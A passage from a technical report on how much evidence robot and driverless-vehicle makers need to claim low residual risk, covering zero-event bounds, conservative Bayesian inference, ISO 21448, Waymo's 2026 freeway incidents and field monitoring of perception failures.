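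Suppose people come into a tractor's path 20 times a year in a field beside a footpath, and the detector misses one in 100. The tractor then fails to stop for someone about once in five years. Either a fence that keeps out nine people in ten or a detector that misses only one in 1,000 would reduce this to about once in 50 years. The fence is easier to verify, because a farmer can count the people who get in over a season, whereas a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss to support a miss rate of one in 1,000.

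But the people who get past a fence are more likely than those it keeps out to be children, or to be asleep in the crop, and the detector may miss one in ten of them. The tractor would then still fail to stop for someone once in five years, so the fence would not have reduced these failures. It would be worse if the manufacturer had left out the detector because of the fence, since the tractor would then fail to stop for both of the people who still got in each year.

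KAN holds that technical measures take precedence over organisational ones, and that detection must cover third parties such as children and people with impaired abilities. It also says that current assistance systems are not safe enough. A warning sign at the gate would not satisfy KAN because it is an organisational measure. Fencing is a technical measure, but few farmers will fence every field.

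In a mine, restricting the zone should improve safety more than better perception would. The operator controls the gates, trains everyone who enters and can fit every pickup with a transmitter that the trucks receive through dust. On an open field the operator has none of this control, so any claim that the zone is empty depends on how strangers behave. The manufacturer therefore has to assume that somebody will be in the crop. Lowering the speed helps most there, since it reduces the risk even to people whom the sensors detect only at the last moment.

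Warnings can also reduce risk. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the robot, its perception system and any people nearby as three interacting state machines, and uses the program PRISM to calculate the probability of each outcome. A developer can then compare the risk reduction from a more expensive detector with that from a more elaborate warning system before building either. However, a horn that sounds only after the machine detects someone does not protect a person the detector misses. An always-on beacon protects that person if they can perceive it and understand what it means.

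Sensors at the edge of the field could combine both approaches. The trial of the Krone and LEMKEN robot used three sensor stations around an area of about 2.6 hectares to track the robot. Similar stations could detect people at the boundary, before the crop hides them, and signal the tractor to slow down or stop. The stations would have to cover every side of the field, and the tractor would have to treat each person who walked in as still present until a station detected that person leaving.

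## How much a small robot fleet can prove about residual risk

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough to compare its injury record with that of human drivers. By its own analysis, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. An independent study of about 50 million miles by the insurers' research institute IIHS found 68% fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

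Even this record has gaps. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to show a significant difference in deaths alone, and its figures pool many software releases. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says the constant changes to the software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it cannot settle whether the cars drive safely there. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol cars.

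A maker with a few hundred robots has much less evidence than Waymo about its residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. A hypothetical fleet of 200 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would log 800,000 hours a year. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours, and the fleet would need more than 22 years to match that. Waymo also had injuries to count, whereas the robot maker hopes to have none and so has to work out how much their absence proves.

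### The zero-event bound

If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−rT). The maker wants T to be long enough that a fleet with a rate of r or higher would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without an event. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so T is about 3/r.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Event-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
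|---|---|---|
| Less than one event per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4.5 months |
| Less than one per million hours | 3 million | 3.75 years |
| Less than one per 10 million hours | 30 million | 37.5 years |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that 95% confidence in a rate below r means that an unsafe fleet would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below r. The same formula applies to cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is no worse.

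A fleet that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/r hours without an event. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. After one event, the fleet needs a total of about 4.7/r hours to support the same claim, which takes nearly six years for a limit of one event per million hours.

### Whether to borrow the limit for performance level d

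Performance level d covers rates from one event per ten million hours to one per million hours. In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, first published on the blog of the manufacturer Universal Robots, Brandt (2023) points out that the upper limit applies to the whole safety function, including any external equipment. He distinguishes this reliability from sensitivity, the force needed to make the robot stop, which he treats as almost a yes-or-no matter. That is reasonable for a robot that reacts to contact, but a learned detector may respond to one person and not to the next, so the maker needs an estimate of how often it misses people.

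The obvious number is the one machine builders already accept for faults, which the PROTECT researchers borrowed for missed detections.

Burton (2022) cautions in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a measured failure rate depends on how often the triggering conditions occur, and that nobody fully knows the distribution of those conditions in a complex environment. For example, a detector that misses crouching people will have a far higher failure rate in a shop where staff fill low shelves than in a corridor, whereas a relay wears out at much the same rate in any dry hall.

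The limit also counts failures of the stopping function rather than missed detections. A failed stopping function can leave everybody unprotected until somebody notices, but it harms nobody if no one comes near in the meantime. A missed detection leaves only one person unprotected, on one occasion, but it always happens when someone is there. The same rate, one event per million hours, can therefore mean quite different amounts of harm. Engineers also choose level d after considering how severe an injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get away. A maker who applies the limit to missed detections and then lowers its risk estimate because most people step aside has counted their chance of escape twice.

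These objections rule out the band as an acceptance criterion by itself, but it is still useful as a rough comparison. If a detector leaves people unprotected a thousand times as often as hardware failures do, money spent on more reliable hardware will hardly reduce the risk.

### Splitting the risk into four factors

The alternative is to split the injury rate into parts, much as Kumar and Bagalwadi do for mining trucks. The parts for the invented fleet might be as follows.

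| Factor | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Exposure: encounters in which a robot has to stop for somebody | 1 in 10 hours |
| Missed detection | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Failure to avoid: the person doesn't get out of the way | 1 in 10 misses |
| Severity: the collision causes a serious injury | 1 in 10 collisions |

Multiplying these gives one serious injury per 10 million hours. Direct observation would take 37.5 years to support that rate, but the maker can now test the detector separately. If the detector misses people with probability p, and encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5% after about 30,000 encounters. The fleet has 80,000 encounters a year, so it could collect that many in four and a half months.

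That is a hundred times faster, but only because the maker has put the last two factors at 1 in 10 each, and both figures need their own evidence. The factors may also depend on one another, as in the mining example, because the people the detector misses are often crouching or lying down and can't jump aside.

The maker also has to know when a robot has missed somebody. If the person steps aside, the robot's log may show nothing unusual. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a related problem in the monitors that decide whether a driverless car should intervene. In its example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses, which a coarse log would record only as four failures. Salako and Muhammad prove that claims based on such coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic,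 even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously.

A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. For the robot fleet, that would mean reviewing recordings from a second sensor. Staged encounters avoid most of this work because the tester knows that a person or dummy was there. At two minutes each, 30,000 staged encounters take 1,000 hours.

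### Repeated scenes, software updates and new sites

The figure of 30,000 is valid only if each encounter is an independent sample of the conditions the robots will meet. Suppose 300 people work around the robots and each accounts for 100 encounters. If a miss depends mainly on a person's build and usual clothes, the fleet has in effect tested 300 people. Finding no misses among 300 people supports a miss probability below 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

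Misses can also come in runs, for example while low sun shines through a loading door. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, represent this with a second unknown, the probability that one failure immediately follows another. If it is 90%, runs average ten misses and begin only a tenth as often as individual misses occur. 30,000 encounters without a miss then support only the claim that the miss probability is below 1 in 1,000. The maker can't learn how long runs would be from a record without misses, so it has to measure their length in other tests, such as repeated approaches in conditions where the detector is known to perform poorly.

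According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If the maker updates its robots every three months, each version runs for 200,000 hours, which at best supports a rate below one event per 67,000 hours. The maker could then operate the fleet for decades without an accident and still be unable to claim a rate below one per million hours for the current version, unless it can justify carrying over evidence from earlier versions.

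A new site can change the miss probability even when the software stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 200 crouching people but never misses anyone else. In a warehouse where crouching people make up 1% of encounters, it misses 1 person in 20,000, which is within the target. In a shop where they make up 10%, it misses 1 in 2,000, which is five times the target. Burton advises developers to choose test inputs that reflect the distribution expected at the place of use. The maker would therefore need separate evidence for the shop or a good argument that the two sites are alike.

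### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The zero-event bound links the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448 to its validation targets. One of the standard's examples of a criterion is a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, which a developer derives from traffic statistics. Under the 3/r rule, a limit of one event per million hours becomes a target of three million hours of testing without an event.

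ISO notes that a single criterion may need several validation targets. For the invented fleet, the criterion could be one serious injury per 10 million hours. The targets would then be 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, a limit on measured impact forces, and a minimum share of people who get out of the way in trials. Burton holds that measuring the failure rate directly will typically not be enough for a learned model. The developer also needs evidence about the model's weaknesses and how well later processing catches its errors.

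A criterion can be a comparison rather than a rate. In another of ISO's examples, the developer compares an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. The maker of a small cleaning robot could compare a bump from the robot with one from a hand-pushed trolley, as long as the maker considers the frailest people who might be in the way.

### Which principles have a baseline for robots

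The number in a criterion has to come from somewhere. Abbaspour and colleagues name four principles that developers use with ISO 21448.

| Principle | What it asks | Baseline for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further measures are out of proportion to their benefit | Needs no accident rate, but somebody has to judge costs and benefits |
| Globally at least as good (GAMAB) | Be no worse than the existing system | Possible where the robot replaces a similar machine |
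| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate | A general figure exists |
| Positive risk balance | Prevent more harm than the system causes | Needs injury rates for the work the robot takes over |

Waymo's analysis shows how much work a fair comparison with an existing system takes. Its researchers took human crash rates from police records in the areas where it operates, corrected the injury figures for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and weighted the rates by where in each city its cars drive. The human benchmark depends heavily on location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. According to Waymo, a lack of data on how much people drive in particular conditions often prevents a finer comparison.

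Robot makers have the same difficulty with less data. The maker of a driverless forklift could start from accidents with manned forklifts, but would also need to know how many hours those forklifts drove near people. A robot that picks cigarette butts out of a lawn would have to be compared with a person using a litter picker. An unfenced robot arm replaces a fenced one, which hardly ever hits a bystander, so "no worse" would be an extremely strict criterion.

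Minimum endogenous mortality uses a baseline that doesn't depend on the machine. In the usual version, from European railway practice, the baseline is the death rate of older children and young teenagers, about 2 in 10,000 a year. A technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. If 400 people work around the 200 robots, the fleet may cause at most 0.004 deaths a year, or one per 200 million robot hours. Supporting a claim that the fleet meets this limit would take 750 years of direct observation. The four-factor calculation makes the claim easier to support. At one serious injury per 10 million hours, the fleet stays within the limit if at most one serious injury in twenty is fatal.

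A positive balance is the hardest to establish, because the maker has to estimate both the harm the robot causes and the harm it prevents, often to different people, as with the walkers and farm workers around a driverless tractor. ALARP fits best with how machine builders already work under ISO 12100, but by itself it can justify a high risk if every remedy is expensive. A small maker would do well to combine it with an upper limit on the risk to each person, which minimum endogenous mortality can supply.

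### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safe operation alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the 1990s debate over civil aviation, which concluded that high confidence has to come partly from other evidence. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with operating data, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before testing begins. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on which distribution the assessor picks.

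Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states an engineering goal ε, which is the rate the developers tried to achieve, and a confidence θ that they achieved it. Many distributions fit these two statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. For event-free operation, this places the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just above the claimed limit r, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. To reach confidence c, the number of event-free hours is then approximately

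T = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (r − ε)

In the car example, the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim is only that the car is as safe as they are. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, it needs 69 million fatality-free miles instead of RAND's 275 million. With 10% confidence, it needs 476 million. If the goal for the invented fleet is one event per 10 million hours and the claim is less than one per million hours, the formula gives these results.

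| Prior confidence in the goal | Event-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 million | 1 year |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 4.1 years |
| 10% | 5.7 million | 7.1 years |
| Not used (zero-event bound) | 3.0 million | 3.75 years |

Most of the confidence in the first row was there before the robots started work. The year of operation raises it only from 90% to 95%, and for a claim ten times weaker than the goal. No amount of clean operation lets the maker claim anything better than the goal. The result therefore depends on whether the initial 90% is justified.

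Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on relatively simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems with similar verification proved sound. A robot with a certified laser scanner backing up its learned detector may qualify. The method helps least with a robot that relies on the learned detector alone, because that robot has no such history, even though its maker needs the method most.

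The method also handles updates. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the earlier evidence carries over. In the car example, 99% confidence in this requires another 19 million miles on top of the 69 million, and 80% confidence requires about another 170 million. For the fleet, 99% confidence requires roughly 240,000 more hours, or under four months, and 80% requires 2.2 million, or nearly three years. At 80%, the new version needs more hours than the old one did, because 80% confidence that it is no worse is a weaker starting point than 90% confidence in a demanding goal. The same calculation applies to a move from one site to another.

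### Simulation, staged tests and pooled data

A simulator can run millions of encounters overnight. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million. But if reflections that the simulator doesn't model cause a miss in 1 of every 5,000 real encounters, a billion simulated encounters without a miss can't establish a lower miss rate for the real robot. Simulation is more convincing when it starts from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Few robot makers have a comparable archive.

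*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a sequence of safety assessments for Singapore. Assessors review the design, simulate scenarios, repeat some of them on a test track and on the road, and then monitor the vehicles after release. They generate the scenarios from recorded traffic and deliberately include dangerous ones more often than they occur naturally.

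This selection saves a small maker a lot of time. If crouching people make up 1% of encounters, 30,000 ordinary encounters include about 300 of them, but the maker can stage those 300 directly. If the robot misses none, the miss probability for crouching people is below 1 in 100, and they contribute less than 1 miss per 10,000 encounters overall. The maker still needs evidence for the other 99% of encounters, and a tester can only stage conditions that somebody has thought of.

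A developer can also stage the release. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer starts with limited deployment and extends it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. If the true rate is as high as one event per 100,000 hours, 20 robots will cause 0.8 events on average in their first year and 200 robots will cause 8. Starting with the smaller fleet exposes fewer people while the maker knows least, but it doesn't shorten the test, and the smaller fleet collects evidence ten times more slowly.

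Makers could also pool their records. Ten fleets of this size would accumulate 3 million hours in four and a half months. Waymo defends pooling data across its software releases by citing studies of automatic emergency braking that combine several manufacturers. Those studies estimate a technology's average effect, but an average of one event per million hours could come from nine makers with no events and one with a rate of one per 100,000. Pooled data would be valuable as the missing baseline for a type of robot, but weak evidence that a particular robot is safe. Waymo's comparison also works because American regulators require operators to report every crash with an injury, and a pool of robot makers would need a similar rule.

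### Making a miss harmless

The severity factor is often the easiest to improve. Slowing a 100-kilogram robot from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 112 joules to 4.5. Brandt points to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, for guidance on acceptable forces. If lower speed and softer surfaces reduce serious injuries from 1 in 10 collisions to 1 in 1,000, the fleet can meet the same criterion with a detector that misses 1 person in 100. Supporting that miss rate takes 300 encounters instead of 30,000.

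Engineers can measure the force of an impact in an afternoon, and the result stays valid after a software update as long as something independent of the learned software enforces the speed limit. The result also covers undiscovered triggering conditions, which neither a Bayesian calculation nor a simulator can do.

Relying on speed and force limits has drawbacks, however. With a miss rate of 1 in 100, the fleet would bump into somebody about 80 times a year, which staff may not tolerate even if nobody is hurt. A gentle push can still knock over an older person, and a haul truck is dangerous at any useful speed. For light, slow robots, limits on speed and force should be the main safety argument, supported by the detector's miss rate. For heavy machines, the miss rate has to be the main argument, so their makers can't avoid collecting the large amount of data needed to show that it is low.

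### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, the developer first judges whether the risk is acceptable. Waymo says that it decides beforehand, in its own safety case, whether its cars are safe enough, and that its crash comparison does not establish this. The company that operates the robots then accepts the remaining risk at its site, sometimes after an outside assessor has approved the machine.

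Society's view of a risk may become clear only later. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard although, according to Waymo, the recent incidents had caused no collision or injury. Reimer told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but that the cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. A maker whose criterion is to be no worse than the existing system may therefore meet it and still lose permission to operate.

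The people who bear the risk have usually had no part in these decisions, and they may not share it equally. One serious injury per 10 million robot hours comes to 0.08 a year for the whole fleet, or an average annual risk of 1 in 5,000 for each of the 400 people around it. But if 20 of them clear jams all day and account for half the encounters, and the other factors are the same for everyone, their risk is 1 in 500 each. A criterion in injuries per robot hour would be the same in both cases, so the maker also needs a limit for the most exposed person.

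## Finding unknown hazards in deployed fleets

A calculation of residual risk covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Others emerge once the robots are in use, and clause 13 of ISO 21448 calls for developers to look for them then. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows in unusual detail how such monitoring works and where it can fail, because US law required Waymo to describe the trouble in public recall filings.

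### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. An internal committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

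According to Waymo, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo did not mention any broken part. Failing to recognise the zone is a performance insufficiency in perception. The wrong priority is a planning problem, which a better detector would not fix. On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software that addressed both problems and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

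*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November. Either these were separate from the three incidents reported on 9 November, or one of the dates is wrong. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes another car that tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280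 on 6 November. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman points out that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. Sataua reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so to "evaluate our performance". To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

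On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns people who direct traffic by hand. A car followed a police officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. At the end of November the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

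Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It called them "largely isolated incidents", but eleven entries in six weeks, after a recall for the same behaviour, are hard to describe as isolated. The scenario had been known since April, when it moved from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). In April and May, Waymo's own committee restricted freeway driving soon after the incidents. In autumn, the incidents continued for almost six weeks, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides only after the DMV's ban. The weak steps were checking whether the June fix had worked and restricting freeway driving again when it had not.

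Waymo's field monitoring found that on 22 September 2025 one of its cars drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo then updated its software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed to fix the problem, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

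The zero-event bound gives a rough estimate of how long a check would take. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November are about one every four and a half days. At an unchanged rate, three days without an incident would happen by chance about half the time. It would take two weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 such weeks to be as confident of a tenfold improvement. If several cars follow each other into the same closure, there are fewer independent events and the wait is longer.

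### What clause 13 asks for

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase and requires the developer to define a field monitoring process before release. The developer has to use this process to look for hazards that the analysis missed, unknown functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and changes in the world that undermine an earlier assumption, such as electric scooters becoming common in a city after a car's release.

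When the process finds a hazard, the developer evaluates the risk and reduces it if it is no longer acceptable. The developer can change the software, narrow the operational design domain or withdraw the function. Waymo narrowed the domain after a separate problem with flooded roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

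Clause 13 of ISO 21448 lets the developer decide which events to record, how quickly to act and how much evidence a fix needs before the function returns to service. In California, the DMV now makes the last of these decisions for autonomous vehicles, whereas a robot maker usually makes it alone. Machine builders also have less guidance, because ISO 12100 has no equivalent clause.

### What to log and how to select it

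The previous section's invented fleet of 200 robots works 800,000 hours a year. If each robot's sensors produce 20 megabytes a second, the fleet generates about 58 petabytes a year, far more than anyone will store or look at. The usual solution is a buffer that the robot constantly overwrites. When a trigger fires, the robot saves the 20 seconds before it and the 10 seconds after it, which comes to 600 megabytes. At 4,000 such events a year, the fleet saves 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

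Each recording needs to include the software version, the site, the robot's speed and load, the light level and the raw readings from every sensor. The fleet also has to count its uneventful hours and encounters so that engineers can calculate failure rates. Ten missed people is a 1% miss rate over 1,000 encounters but 0.01% over 100,000.

The choice of triggers largely determines which hazards the maker can find.

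| Trigger | What it can reveal | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop or bumper contact | People whom the robot detected late or hit | People who stepped aside in time |
| Disagreement between sensors | People whom one sensor missed | People whom both missed |
| High out-of-distribution score | Scenes unlike the training data | Errors in familiar-looking scenes |
| Human intervention, such as a pressed stop button | Dangers that the robot did not register | Anything that happens with nobody watching |
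| Near miss, by distance or time to collision | Late braking and narrow gaps | People whom no sensor detected |
| Random sample | Common problems that nobody suspected | Rare problems |

Random sampling is easy to leave out because most of what it collects is dull, but it is the only method listed that doesn't depend on somebody's idea of what danger looks like. It gives only a coarse estimate of the miss rate, however. If the maker reviews one hour in a thousand, it reviews 800 hours a year, containing about 80 encounters. Finding no misses among them supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 27.

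Out-of-distribution scores come from runtime monitors, programs that check a learned model while it runs. A monitor can examine the model's input, internal activity or output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) groups problematic inputs by how they differ from the training data. An object may fall outside the model's categories, such as a dog when the model has no category for dogs. The image may be degraded, for instance by fog or a defective sensor. Or a familiar object may have unfamiliar attributes, such as a person in winter clothes when the training images came from summer.

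Models also make mistakes on ordinary images. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that images unlike the training data are dangerous or that images like it are safe, and they want developers to judge monitors by how well the monitors catch wrong predictions. New ceiling lamps in a warehouse could raise the score of every image for weeks without causing a miss, while a worker crouching in a normal coat in a normal aisle may barely change it. The score is useful for choosing which recordings to review, but a low score is weak evidence that the robot missed nobody.

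A monitor can be much simpler if it doesn't have to interpret the scene. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. Whenever the braking distance is longer, the event is a near miss worth saving, regardless of whether the camera system recognized the obstacle.

### The person who leaves no trace

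If a learned detector misses a person who then steps aside, the robot's log looks the same as it would for an empty aisle. No trigger fires, and the maker may count the hour as evidence of safety. A fleet with a poor detector can therefore build up a good safety record if bystanders are alert.

A robot's logs can show that its camera missed a person only if another sensor detected them. On many robots, that sensor is the safety scanner. The software can save a recording whenever the scanner detects an object about as wide as a leg where the camera detects nobody. Most of these objects will be trolleys and table legs, so the maker might keep recordings of every moving object and a sample of the stationary ones that weren't there on the robot's previous trip. Without that sample, the maker would lose recordings of people who stay still, such as a worker tying a shoe.

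Comparing frames over time can partly replace a second sensor for finding missed detections. If the camera first detects someone 2 metres away on an open floor, with no shelf or doorway nearby, that person was almost certainly in view earlier. An analyst can play the recording backwards and count the frames in which the detector missed them. This finds late detections but not people whom the detector never found. A larger model that is too slow for the robot can also check the recordings afterwards, but it is a poor check for people in other postures if its training images, like the robot's, mostly show people standing up.

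Suppose the scanner registers 50,000 people in a year and the camera misses five of them. The camera's miss rate is then 1 in 10,000 among people the scanner registered. This rate excludes anyone lying below the scan plane. It also excludes people missed when steam blinds both sensors, because there is then no disagreement between the sensors to record. Checking for those cases requires a few fixed cameras or staged walk-throughs with a dummy.

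### Labelling, and when to restrict a function

For each saved event, a reviewer should separately record whether a person was there, when each sensor detected them, which condition probably caused the problem, and what would have happened if the person hadn't moved. The last question matters because the actual outcome depends so much on luck. Two reviewers should label a share of the events independently. Reviewers must be able to answer "cause unknown", or they will force new problems into old categories.

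The maker should decide before release which events will lead it to restrict the fleet. For these robots, one confirmed failure to detect a person inside the stopping distance could be enough for the maker to lower the speed that same day wherever the condition suspected of causing the failure occurs. If the same kind of failure happens again after a fix, the maker could withdraw the function until someone outside the development team has reviewed the evidence. Severity should count for more than frequency, since one failure to stop for a toddler may be more urgent than ten incidents of brushing past adults.

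A restriction also has to depend on something the robot or the operator can recognise. A robot whose detector misses crouching people can't reliably slow down near them, but it can slow down in aisles with low shelves, because the aisles are on the map. Similarly, Waymo couldn't keep its cars out of closed lanes because the cars did not always recognise those lanes, so it had to stop driving on freeways altogether.

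When a new hazard is found in a learned detector, robots that also have a certified scanner can keep working if they use the camera only to drive faster. The operator can limit them to the lower speed that is safe with the scanner alone. A tractor that depends on its camera to tell people from maize has to stop because it has no such fallback.

### Letting experts name new triggering conditions

Even 4,000 recordings a year are a lot for experts to study closely. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to pick out the few that existing knowledge doesn't explain. Most of the team worked at the car supplier Bosch.

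One published method starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. Experts draw the arrows. In the published example, weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether a lidar detector misses an object. Occlusion and truncation (part of the object lying outside the view) also affect whether the detector misses it. The probabilities come from counting cases in the training data. If 1,000 objects were largely hidden and the detector missed 300 of them, the table entry for a miss under that condition is 0.3.

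The method then looks up how probable each outcome in new data was. An outcome's p-value is roughly the share of training outcomes that were at least as improbable. Suppose the table gives a 1% chance of missing a car in full view on a dry road, and outcomes at least that improbable make up 2% of the training data. Missing such a car then has a p-value of about 0.02, below the limit of 0.05 that Adee and colleagues chose. Some outcomes will fall below the limit by chance, so the method flags a scene only if more than 5% of its objects have outcomes below the limit. One such miss in a scene with ten cars is enough to flag it, because that is 10% of the objects.

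Experts look at the flagged scenes and name conditions that might explain them. They add a condition to the network, fill in the tables again and repeat the test. If fewer scenes are flagged, the condition explains something the old network didn't.

Adee and colleagues tried this with data from four lidars on the roof of a car, driven mostly on European motorways. They report about 20,000 instances, but their breakdown by setting adds up to 200,508, of which only 863 are urban. They used 80% of the data for the tables and treated the other 20% as new. On average, the test flagged 3.68% of the scenes. For missed objects, the experts found a possible new condition in 33 flagged scenes and none in another 29. The experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. They named cars loaded on a trailer five times and construction twice.

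| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban setting affects missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive, too little urban data |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving affects missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
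| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The method does save labour. At the same rate, 4,000 robot events would leave about 150 for the experts. The discovery is modest, since few engineers would be surprised that a detector misses more cars in dense traffic. Adee and colleagues also tested the idea on the same recordings that had suggested it, and they concede that a third factor might explain the effect of density. Nobody could test the more unusual suggestions, such as cars on trailers and construction, because they had no labels.

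The method flags surprising scenes, which are not necessarily dangerous, and it can flag a scene because the detector did unexpectedly well. It also requires ground truth about what was in each scene. Adee and colleagues used labelled boxes around the vehicles, but their experts still attributed eight occurrences to errors in those labels. A robot fleet would have to get this information from its second sensor.

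Ferreira and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the literature on monitoring deals with detecting unsafe predictions as they occur. Such a monitor can slow the robot immediately, but it doesn't tell engineers what caused the problem, so a fleet also needs later analysis.

### Estimating how much is still unknown

After a year of labelling, the maker will want to know how many surprises are left. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a partial answer. Suppose the reviewers have sorted 4,000 logged events by kind of trigger, and 12 kinds occurred exactly once. Then

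chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ 12 / 4,000 = 0.3%

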